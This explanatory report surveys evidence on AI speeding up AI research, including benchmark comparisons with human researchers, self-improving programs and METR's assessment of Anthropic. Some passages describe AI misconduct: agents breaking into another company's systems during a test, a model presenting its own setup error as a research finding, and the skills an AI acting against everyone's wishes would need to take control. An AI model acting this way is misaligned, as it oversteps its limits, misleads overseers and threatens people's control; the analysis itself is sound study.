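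Broad capability accelerates too only if enough of each gain in algorithmic efficiency carries over to it. Suppose efficiency grows by 10% a month and each 1% gain adds 0.5% to broad capability, which then grows by about 5% a month. If faster research raises efficiency growth to 20% a month, but each 1% gain now adds only 0.25%, broad capability still grows at about the same rate. When the growth exponent p is 1.1, each doubling of efficiency raises its growth rate by 7%, so broad capability would stop accelerating if the carry-over fell by about 7% with each doubling.

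Cunningham and colleagues give a reason why it might fall. Larger models and more computation may be enough to surpass people at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, but not at practical work for which there is little training data. They think narrow capability is more likely than broad capability to accelerate in the near term, but admit that the division is a strong simplification. The skills that advanced fastest would probably include much of mathematics, programming and perhaps computational chemistry, so "narrow" progress could still lead to new materials and solutions to famous problems.

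Research supports the idea that checking matters. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which nine language models revised draft literary translations in seven language pairs. The revisions mostly improved fluency, style and terminology. They did much less to improve faithfulness to the original, which is harder for a model to judge.

But some AI research tasks aren't checkable. Chen and colleagues identify choosing the direction of research as the bottleneck that keeps people involved, and part of that job is deciding what is worth testing. A system that lacked this judgement would lack a skill the loop requires, however good it was at programming. A system with narrow abilities still needs every skill the job requires, unless people fill the gaps.

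Narrow progress could also turn into broad progress. Cunningham and colleagues imagine a system that, while trying only to do well on benchmarks, discovers a way for AI to learn from very few examples while in use. The system might soon pick up many practical skills.

### Growth spurts

Even within AI research, a skill can be too narrow to keep progress accelerating, which is how the temporary "growth spurts" mentioned earlier come to an end. In the simplest case that Cunningham and colleagues consider, training a model takes two kinds of computation whose costs add up:

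1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two components, and AI can improve only A₂. The table shows how many times more efficient the whole process becomes, which depends on the second component's initial share of the computation.

| Improvement in A₂ | Share 50% | Share 90% | Share 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 |
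| Unlimited | 2 | 10 | 100 |

In the first column, a 1% gain in A₂ initially makes the whole process about 0.5% more efficient. After A₂ has improved tenfold, the second component takes only 9% of the remaining computation, so another 1% gain makes the process only about 0.09% more efficient. The feedback weakens even though AI is as good as ever at improving A₂. It would strengthen again if AI learned to improve A₁.

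A spurt also ends sooner if the component has little room to improve. If a program accounts for half of a process's computation and already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, perfecting it makes the whole process only a third more efficient. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may still have much room to improve.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest looking for the largest spurts in work where tests are easy to run, such as making finished models run faster, and expect less from designing new architectures. A spurt could still matter a great deal. In the last column of the table, it would end only when the process was 100 times as efficient, and a gain that large might come before AI had learned to improve the remaining 1%.

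### Measures that reach infinity harmlessly

Some measures of AI ability could go to infinity without anything dramatic happening. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. If it gets through 99% of hours without a mistake, the average is 100 hours. At 99.9% the average is 1,000 hours, and at 100% it is infinite, though that last step raises reliability by only 0.1 percentage points.

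Ord compares this to a mistake in the early study of black holes. The original equations contained an infinity at the edge of the hole, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the coordinates and not from anything happening there.

METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the average time between mistakes. An AI with an infinite time horizon could do tasks like those in METR's test with perfect reliability, however long they were. It might still be worse than people at learning on the job, learning from a few examples or being creative, because the test doesn't measure these. Another system might also solve much harder computer tasks with less computation.

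Ord applies the same reasoning to computing power. Much recent progress comes from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check. Where nobody has a clear way to grade the answers, even unlimited computation might not take a system past human level. So an infinite score on one measure wouldn't imply that AI was better than people at everything. Nor would weakness in some areas make it safe, since the abilities that had advanced most might include the dangerous ones.

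### Can a narrow skill do harm by itself?

Breaking into computers is the clearest case. AI can practise this skill because an attack either works or doesn't. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2026 report by OpenAI that AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, and drafted repairs for them. These flaws let someone with limited access to a computer gain more control over it. The same search would help an attacker find flaws to exploit.

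It may be hard to build a system that is excellent at programming and bad at hacking, since both depend on understanding how programs go wrong. If so, faster AI research would also make systems better at hacking, because programming is one of the first skills it would improve.

AI agents can use such skills without anyone telling them to, as OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026 when they broke into another company's systems during a security test.

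Cryptography is narrower still, since much of it is pure mathematics. Most encryption is safe only while nobody has a fast way to solve certain mathematical problems, and AI already does research on what computers can solve quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite an AI-assisted, computer-checked proof of a conjecture about how much quantum computers can speed up calculations. That proof doesn't break any encryption, but a fast method for solving one of the problems behind encryption could expose systems that millions of people rely on, even if the AI that found it understood nothing about those people.

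Skill at persuasion might do less by itself. A chatbot that could change someone's mind about an economic policy might still be unable to talk them into handing over a password or disobeying a court.

None of these skills would shift control by itself. Someone who broke into a bank or read a government's secret messages would still have to use the money or the secrets. But the AI doesn't have to supply the other skills if it has a human user. A criminal gang or an intelligence agency already has people who can choose targets, move money and make threats, and may lack only the ability to break in.

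The targets will have AI too. Genewein and colleagues expect cheaper AI to lead both attackers and defenders to use far more of it, and think that such contests may require the most advanced models. Defenders who used last year's model to save money could be at a serious disadvantage, even if it was good enough for all their other work.

### Skills that are hard to speed up

Many skills useful for gaining power are harder to practise than hacking. Nobody can run a thousand trial elections to see which strategy works. Genewein and colleagues list the weather, living organisms, economies and societies as systems that may be too complex to simulate accurately. Experiments on them have to happen in real time, so a faster thinker still has to wait for the results, as with the slow tests in Luuk's model.

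Even a perfect reasoner can forecast a chaotic system only so far ahead, because small measurement errors grow. If the error doubles every two days, measuring everything a thousand times as precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about 20 days, and a million times as precisely by about 40. If politics is anything like this, no system could plan a takeover years ahead and expect events to follow the plan.

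Chaos makes events hard to predict, which is a good objection to stories about a machine that foresees everything. It does less to show that people are safe from AI, because humans have seized power throughout history without being able to predict the future. They did it by reacting to events faster or better than their opponents. Chaos also makes planning hard for the defenders, and an AI that could follow a thousand developments at once might gain more from it than they would.

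Genewein and colleagues warn that we can rarely tell from general limits such as these whether a particular achievement is possible. An AI that could never predict an economy might still be able to make money trading in it.

### How much breadth would be enough?

By Genewein and colleagues' standard, a superintelligent system would reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of experts who had worked together on one problem for ten years, on virtually every task people care about. A system would need much less ability to gain control. It would need to be good enough at every step of one workable route to power, except the steps that people would do for it.

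A missing skill can still make a plan fail. Suppose a plan has five steps, each requiring a different skill, and every step has to succeed. A system with a 99% chance at four steps and a 5% chance at the fifth succeeds less than 5% of the time. A system with an 80% chance at every step succeeds 33% of the time, although it is worse at four of the five. So an AI with exceptional abilities and one serious weakness may be less dangerous than a moderately good all-rounder.

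The system is more likely to succeed if it can try the weak step again. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 60 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. A system guessing at flaws in a program may get this many attempts, because most failures go unnoticed, but one trying to bribe a general probably won't. Gaps in an AI's abilities therefore protect people best where a failed attempt alerts them.

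The breadth required also depends on who is trying to gain control. A small group with obedient AI needs the least breadth from it, since the group's members can do the planning and negotiating themselves. An AI acting against everyone's wishes would have to get and keep access to computers, pay for what it needs, find people or robots to do physical work, and deal with attempts to stop it. It could do all this without being able to forecast the weather or write a good novel. A gradual handover of decisions to AI requires the widest range of skills, because AI would have to replace people in many jobs. In each job, though, it would only have to be good enough for an employer to prefer it.

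These gaps may not last. Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the ability to learn quickly, and distinguish it from what an agent can already do. Genewein and colleagues point out that developers could train one copy of a system in a new speciality and then duplicate it as many times as they needed. People would have time to notice a new skill and prepare for it if training took years, but if it took days, a test showing that a system couldn't do something would soon be out of date.

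## How do AI systems compare with people at AI research today?

The threshold argument starts from the premise that AI will become at least slightly better than people at designing AI, and cheap enough for a developer to run many copies. In 2026 several groups tested parts of this premise directly, and their results seem to conflict. The best AI system beat experienced researchers at choosing experiments in one test, but in another, no system did any task well enough to replace an employee.

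### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the ability to design good experiments on a given problem and draw the right conclusions from them. Its eight open-ended AI research problems cover subjects such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. In a sample problem, the researcher must pick 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. The score depends on how well a small model trained on that selection predicts good-quality text in all nine.

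The test separates research ideas from programming. The AI system or human expert describes each experiment in words, and another AI system, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip. The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the subject before they started. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

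Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much chip time the AI and the expert needed to reach the same score. If the AI needs 20 hours to match an expert's 40-hour score, it is twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for an expert, including salary. AI is past research parity on these problems, and its advantage is much larger in cost than in skill.

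The efficiency with which the best models reach a good result has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results after the full 40 hours has doubled only every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration.

The experts were still better at deciding whether a result meant anything. The best of them used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

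Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component that was new to the research literature. The experts' submissions contained none either. The experts tuned a known recipe in 20% of cases, combined known components in 72% and changed the structure of a known component in 8%. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something, so the test is weak evidence about whether models or experts would be better at it.

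The clear scoring may favor AI more. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the best expert's to 0.54 times. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison is unfair to the AI because the experts could see their scores. But researchers at AI companies often have to work out how to measure progress, and their experiments use far more than one chip.

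Two further experiments bear on whether AI researchers could manage with fewer chips. Opus 5.0 was about 1.4 times as efficient when made to think for longer between experiments, though this too could be chance. Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, since a researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. The best models have closed half the gap between a naive guess and the most accurate prediction that random variation allows. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of it by about 2030. Models can therefore replace some experiments with thought, but current ones are far from doing without experiments altogether.

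Choosing experiments better would also strengthen the feedback loop. On TasteVal, efficiency has recently doubled for every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so each point raises the efficiency of the chips used for experiments by about 16%. Jaffe and Sherburn used this rate in Cunningham and colleagues' model. If AI directed every experiment and the company spent nothing on human researchers, acceleration would sustain itself for most plausible values of the model's other inputs. If human researchers still accounted for a third of research spending, acceleration would sustain itself only for the more favourable values, and not at all if experiments accounted for more than about 30% of research spending. The estimates given earlier suggest that experiments accounted for about 60% of OpenAI's research spending in 2024. These projections assume that what Jaffe and Sherburn measured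 on one chip also holds in a large company.

Favaro and Clark (2026) also compared research decisions and reported that AI's choice won 64% of the comparisons in April 2026. The win rate doesn't measure how much progress the better choice would have brought.

### Progress for the same money

In July 2026 METR proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which AI and people make equal progress. AI often does better on smaller budgets because it finds some improvements quickly, but it runs out of improvements sooner, so people overtake it on larger budgets.

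METR compared AI agents with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model to the level of GPT-2 as fast as possible. Contestants had already cut the time from 45 minutes to about 86 seconds. Based mainly on interviews with two contestants, METR estimated that each further 1% takes a person about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. It measured each agent's expenditure horizon, the amount of spending beyond which people would be better value. After more than $10,000 of spending, the agents' horizons were between zero and $3,000, so the best agent did as well as people up to a gain of about 1.2%.

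GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their final versions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. Experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost of most attempts. The agents probably ran them inefficiently, although METR thinks a cheaper setup would not have changed the horizons much. The estimate of what people achieve is also very rough.

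The contest is only one problem, the models it trains are tiny, and METR tested AI working alone. A person using AI might do better than either alone. The results are therefore good evidence that mid-2026 AI could not replace the contestants, but weak evidence about how much it could help them.

### Meeting a professional standard

Epoch AI judged AI by the standard it expects of its own employees. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a first round in October, when Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its daily work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, whereas Epoch would hand a task over to AI only if all of its requirements were met.

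Failing one requirement can ruin a whole piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, which would have misled any reader who didn't check the setup.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that newer models still did not meet the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

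Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have similar ECI scores but were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. This gap is a reason to be cautious about estimates of the feedback loop that assume each ECI point adds a fixed percentage to research productivity.

Epoch studies AI rather than building it, so some of its tasks, such as designing a graphic, have little to do with improving algorithms. Epoch also removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If a set of tasks leaves out whatever AI has mastered, AI will look unready no matter how much it improves.

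*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* is a closer test of AI research. It gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them without seeing the papers. They did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission and rejected both attempts. R&D World, a trade publication, reports scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

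The agents misjudged what makes research worth publishing and were bad at abandoning approaches that weren't working. This is early evidence from only two questions, and the reviewers may have been harder on approaches that differed from their own. But a second model with different software failed in the same ways.

### Why these results can all be true

Some of the difference comes from the models. METR's best result came from models such as Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 0.84 on TasteVal, slightly worse than the best experts. The later Opus 5.5 scored 2.3. But the age of the models can't explain Epoch's November result, which came from Fable 5.2, a newer model than either.

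The starting points also differed. TasteVal's problems were new, so a good researcher could make large gains in 40 hours by applying known methods. NanoGPT speedrun contestants had already used most of those methods. AI could be very good at applying published methods and still do badly on problems where people have already applied them.

One serious mistake is also enough to fail Epoch's test. If a task has ten requirements and an AI has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time. Even with a 95% chance for each, it would fail four times in ten. On TasteVal, by contrast, a bad experiment only wastes some chip time, because the researcher can see the score and try something else.

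The biggest difference is who decided what to work on and how to measure success. Jaffe and Sherburn decided both for their models, while the agents working on the conference questions had to decide what would count as an answer. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about that study, argues that most tests of AI research cover only narrow tasks with easily checked results. So AI can outperform people on those tests while still needing people to set the problem.

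### Programs that improve themselves

Given a problem with a clear score, a program can also try to improve its own code. The Gödel machine had to prove that a change would help before making it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI presented in 2025, tests the change instead. It consists of an AI model and a program that gives the model tools for writing software, and it improves the program like this:

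1. It picks a version of the program from an archive of earlier versions. At the start, the archive contains only one.
2. That version looks at programming problems it failed to solve and proposes a change to its own code, such as a better tool for editing files.
3. It makes the change, which produces a new version.
4. The new version attempts a set of programming problems and gets a score.
5. If it still works, it joins the archive, even if another version scored higher, and the process starts again.

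Over 80 rounds, the share of problems the system solved on SWE-bench, a test that uses real software faults, rose from 20% to 50%. On a second test, with problems in several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. This was a real but small case of self-improvement, because the versions got better at programming, the same skill they used to change themselves.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in the same year, improves other programs instead of its own code. AI models propose changes to an algorithm, an automatic test rates each change, and the models build on the best ones. AlphaEvolve found a way to schedule work in Google's data centres that recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. It also made one program used in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their total training time by 1%. That program must have taken up only about 5%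 of the training time, so no improvement to it could have saved more than that.

Later systems have done better at the same kind of work. In March 2026, the researcher Andrej Karpathy set an AI agent to work on a small language model. In two days it tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that worked, which together cut training time by about 11% (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026, *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*). TTT-Discover, a system from January 2026, keeps training its own model while it works on a problem. It beat the best human versions of a GPU kernel, a low-level program that runs on AI chips, by more than 15%.

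Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reported that Anthropic's Fable had written a kernel that ran 18.7 times as fast as an optimised standard version. The next best model Clark lists reached 14.4 times. Clark gives no result for a human expert, so these figures show progress between models but not how the models compare with people. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, but the benchmark's official leaderboard also ranks Fable's kernel as the fastest.

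### Why these loops level off

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) divides self-improvement into proposing changes, evaluating them, selecting some and applying them. A system can get better at its tasks while the method for carrying out these four steps stays the same. Such gains show that the method works, but not that the system has become better at improving itself.

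The Darwin Gödel Machine kept the same underlying AI model and the same way of choosing and testing new versions. Better tools helped the model use abilities it already had, but tools can only do so much for a model that doesn't understand the problem. Chen and colleagues mention a related weakness in automated research that they call "scientific amnesia", in which results improve from one project to the next but the system learns nothing about how to do research.

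A fixed test becomes a less reliable measure of progress once a system gets good at it. A study in METR's *Notes* found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the recent AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench, the test the Darwin Gödel Machine used. An improvement loop guided only by the test score can't distinguish those changes from acceptable ones, so it may work toward changes that maintainers don't want.

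Random variation can also make a loop appear to improve a program when it hasn't. Suppose a system tests 100 useless changes, and chance typically moves each score by 1%. The best of the 100 will look about 2.5% better than the original. If the system keeps that change and repeats the process, the record will show steady progress even though the program is no better. This is probably what happened to GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 in the NanoGPT contest. Testing the winners again catches the error, but every extra test takes chip time.

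When no automatic test exists, a model often has to judge its own work. Chen and colleagues call this a self-confirming loop. If the model wrongly rates a method as good, it will both use the method and approve of the results. Hong found that models preferred their own work to better work by people, a bias that would make such a loop go wrong.

Loops also lose variety. Chen and colleagues report that when models revise text, they pull it towards what they would have written themselves. If a model then trains on its revisions, unusual approaches become rarer with each round. For example, if 10% of its solutions use an unusual method and each round halves that share, only 0.3% will use it after five rounds. That method might have been the one that worked on harder problems. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps lower-scoring versions in its archive to avoid this, because a version that does badly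 now may lead to a better one later.

These are good reasons to expect any one loop to level off, but AI companies don't have to rely on one loop. They can train a new model, write a harder test or have a person look at the results, and then start again. Closed loops are therefore better evidence of what AI can do between interventions than of how fast AI can progress.

### The apples within reach

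Cunningham and Shetty compare an AI research agent to a robot that picks apples. The robot quickly picks every apple it can reach and then stops. People have to pick the rest until someone builds a taller robot.

Suppose an algorithm has 100 possible improvements of equal value. People find one for every $2,500 they spend. An AI can find only the easiest 20, but at $500 each. The first $10,000 spent on the AI yields 20 improvements, which would have cost $50,000 with people, and the next $10,000 yields none. This AI has an expenditure horizon of $50,000, but an identical AI that started with those 20 improvements already made would have a horizon of zero.

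If this is right, counting copies is misleading. One AI may do as much as one person, but two may do much less than two people, because both are limited to the same easy improvements. A company with a million such researchers would run out of these very quickly and then have to wait for a better model. This is a more serious problem for the argument from numbers than duplicated effort, since better organisation would not solve it.

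Two improvements made with AI's help in the NanoGPT contest each cut training time by about 1%. People contributed Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, which cut the time by 21% and was later used to train much larger models. Cunningham and Shetty estimated in early 2026 that, before getting stuck, agents could make about as much progress on a well-studied problem as a professional could in a month.

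That estimate is probably out of date. Jaffe and Sherburn found that 21% of GPT-5's 40-hour attempts were still improving after 30 hours, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. Newer AI systems keep finding improvements for longer, which in the apple-picking model means that the robot is getting taller. The model takes the robot's height as given, and doesn't show whether the apples it picks help to build the next robot. If they do, progress could come in a series of jumps, each made possible by the one before. The jumps might look like a smooth curve, because companies release new systems often and every human discovery puts a few more apples within AI's reach.

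### Which parts of research are past parity?

AI already does better than people at some research tasks that have a clear score. It has written a version of at least one GPU kernel that outperforms the best human versions, and on small problems it chooses experiments better than experienced researchers at about a thirtieth of the cost. It can also do the engineering for a whole research project without help, though nobody has compared its speed or quality with a person's on projects of that size.

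Judging research is harder for AI systems. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, and compared their answers with the views of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, while guessing would give 50%. The researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time after discussing the proposals and revising their scores, but much less before that. The models had no such discussion, so part of the gap may come from the procedure. Also, nobody carried out all the proposals to see which ones worked.

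AI also seems to be worse at choosing questions than at answering them, and not only in AI research. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared AI with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Hall and Myers also note that AI is solving extremely complex open problems in mathematics, where someone has usually stated the question already. AI can therefore still produce deep answers even if it lacks original questions.

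The premise of the threshold argument is therefore true of parts of AI research, but not yet of all of it. Owen (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, using a separate test called InnovationEval. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty research tasks at a leading AI company and rated how far AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. The ratings are Epoch's own judgement, but repeating them would show whether the remaining human work is shrinking or only changing.

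It will be hardest to tell when AI matches people at choosing research questions. Measuring a kernel's speed takes seconds, but finding out whether a question was worth asking can take years. AI could become better than people at choosing questions well before anyone has the results to prove it.

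## How much is AI speeding up AI research at the leading companies?

Tests on separate tasks can show that AI does part of a researcher's job well, but not how much sooner the next model arrives as a result. Measuring that requires comparing a company's progress before and after its researchers came to rely on AI, and companies keep most of the necessary data secret. In late summer 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its data.

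### METR's estimate

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, whose results a computer or a language model can grade. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

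The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

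When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, so part of its acceleration would not be real. METR's other explanation is that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the comparison with them misleading.

The shape of the curve is also open to dispute. Much of the rise came with Mythos, a line of Anthropic models larger than its Opus models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that one jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fits the data quite well. This matters because a company can repeat a jump that came from building a bigger model only by building an even bigger one. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an earlier analysis of the first Mythos model, raised the possibility that the jump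 came from extra computing power and would be temporary. METR, which saw Anthropic's figures for training compute, is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration.

METR could also include models that Anthropic had not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that this raised the estimate to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published with an earlier model. Anyone looking only at public models can still argue that there was a single jump and no change in the underlying pace.

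### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to delete any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it deleted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still say what kinds of evidence were missing.

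METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety before METR reached any conclusion about it. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future by criticising the deletions. METR also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out.

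The published scores support some acceleration, but confidence that it is close to twofold rests partly on METR's judgement of evidence that nobody else can check. METR's researchers did not all agree, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Still, METR had far more evidence than any previous outside evaluator, and it had no shares to sell, while Anthropic was about to offer shares to the public.

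### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors played a larger part when the acceleration began in late 2025. METR's reasons for the 80% estimate are in the deleted material, so this is the weakest of its main figures.

Progress can speed up without AI doing any research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tested whether steady or accelerating curves better predicted scores that were left out when fitting them. Three of the four measures it studied had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, which human researchers came up with. METR's baseline period already includes the first reasoning models, but later improvements in their training could have contributed to the new acceleration.

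If METR is right, AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026):

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If each supplied half of it and compute keeps growing as before, algorithmic progress has to triple for the overall pace to double.
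2. If researchers and experimental compute matter equally, and σ (the elasticity of substitution between them) is 1, researchers have to become nine times as productive to triple algorithmic progress.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the gain needed after several months is larger than the gain needed at the start.

Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up, Cotra estimates that the gain needed at the start is four- to ninefold and that the present gain is perhaps tenfold. The table shows the first two steps applied to METR's range of estimates, assuming AI accounts for 80% of each increase.

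| Overall pace (old pace = 1) | Pace if only AI's contribution counts | Pace of algorithmic progress | Gain in researchers' productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 times |
| 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.7 times |
| 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 6 times |
| 2.9 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 16 times |

Small differences in the measured pace imply large differences in how much AI must be helping researchers. At a pace of 1.4, the figure for all developers, AI would be a very good tool, while at 2.9 each researcher would be doing more than two weeks' work every day. Cotra's tenfold figure is therefore only as reliable as METR's twofold one.

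### What the companies measure themselves

Anthropic's own figures mostly measure code output. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. By the third quarter, the figure was more than 45 times the 2024 level and AI was writing over 90% of the code, according to the company's October securities filing. Anthropic's research is very unlikely to have sped up nearly as much. The company itself called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

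METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimated how much more productive researchers would be if they produced eight times as much code and each line were as good and as concise as before. Under standard economic assumptions, their productivity more than doubled in every model Kwa tried. For example, if coding has a weight of one third and the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work (σ) is 1, eight times as much code doubles a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. The assumption about quality is the obvious weak point, because AI can easily produce long-winded code.

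The share of research that AI leads is more relevant. Anthropic put it at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February, but that figure comes from ratings by the company's own models. The work AI leads is also probably not typical of the rest. By Anthropic's account, Claude could already match skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remained in choosing goals. The hundredfold growth in computing power that OpenAI devotes to internal coding shows how much AI its researchers use, not how much they gain from it.

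Companies also ask their staff how much AI helps them. Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold productivity gain from the first Mythos model. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, explains that for this to be true, AI would have to help as much as if every employee did four hours of work in each hour, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood thought this very unlikely. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff now informally report a gain of about twelvefold, close to the tenfold estimate derived from METR's figures. The agreement is encouraging, but both numbers could easily be off by a factor of two or more.

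There are good reasons to distrust such reports. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers said that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Looking back to March 2025, they estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. Yet a METR trial that began in February 2025 found that AI made experienced open-source programmers about 20% slower.

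METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that this probably made AI look less useful than it was, because the programmers who gained most from it were the most likely to refuse. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

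Another approach is to look at results. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) plotted public discoveries over time and looked for changes in slope. By August, people and AI were finding security flaws much faster than before and mathematical results somewhat faster, but the rate of improvements to algorithms had not changed dramatically. Improving algorithms is the closest of the three to AI research, so this is evidence against a large speed-up. However, the data include only published discoveries, and a company that had found a better way to train models would have good reason to keep it secret.

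Revenue is mostly public, but it can also mislead. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and the total sped up only because Anthropic became a larger part of it.

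*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends better measures: how researchers divide their time, how much of the research budget goes to chips instead of people, and whether AI helps safety teams as much as other teams. The last would be especially useful because METR's estimate doesn't show whether safety research has sped up too.

### The thresholds companies have set

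Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for automated AI research that a company can meet without anything close to infinite, or even self-sustaining, acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the two ways to meet it.

A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would be close to research parity. Anthropic says its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not seem close to being able to do this.

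The other condition is a doubled pace, meaning as much progress in one year as Anthropic would otherwise make in two. The company compares its pace with what it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it made before it had that help. It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that continuing the trend would bring even greater acceleration. Either an observed or an expected doubling can meet the condition.

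Anthropic's position changed quickly in the second half of 2026:

| Date | What Anthropic said |
|---|---|
| August | Research had sped up, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| 2 November | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 has not met it, though this is uncertain |
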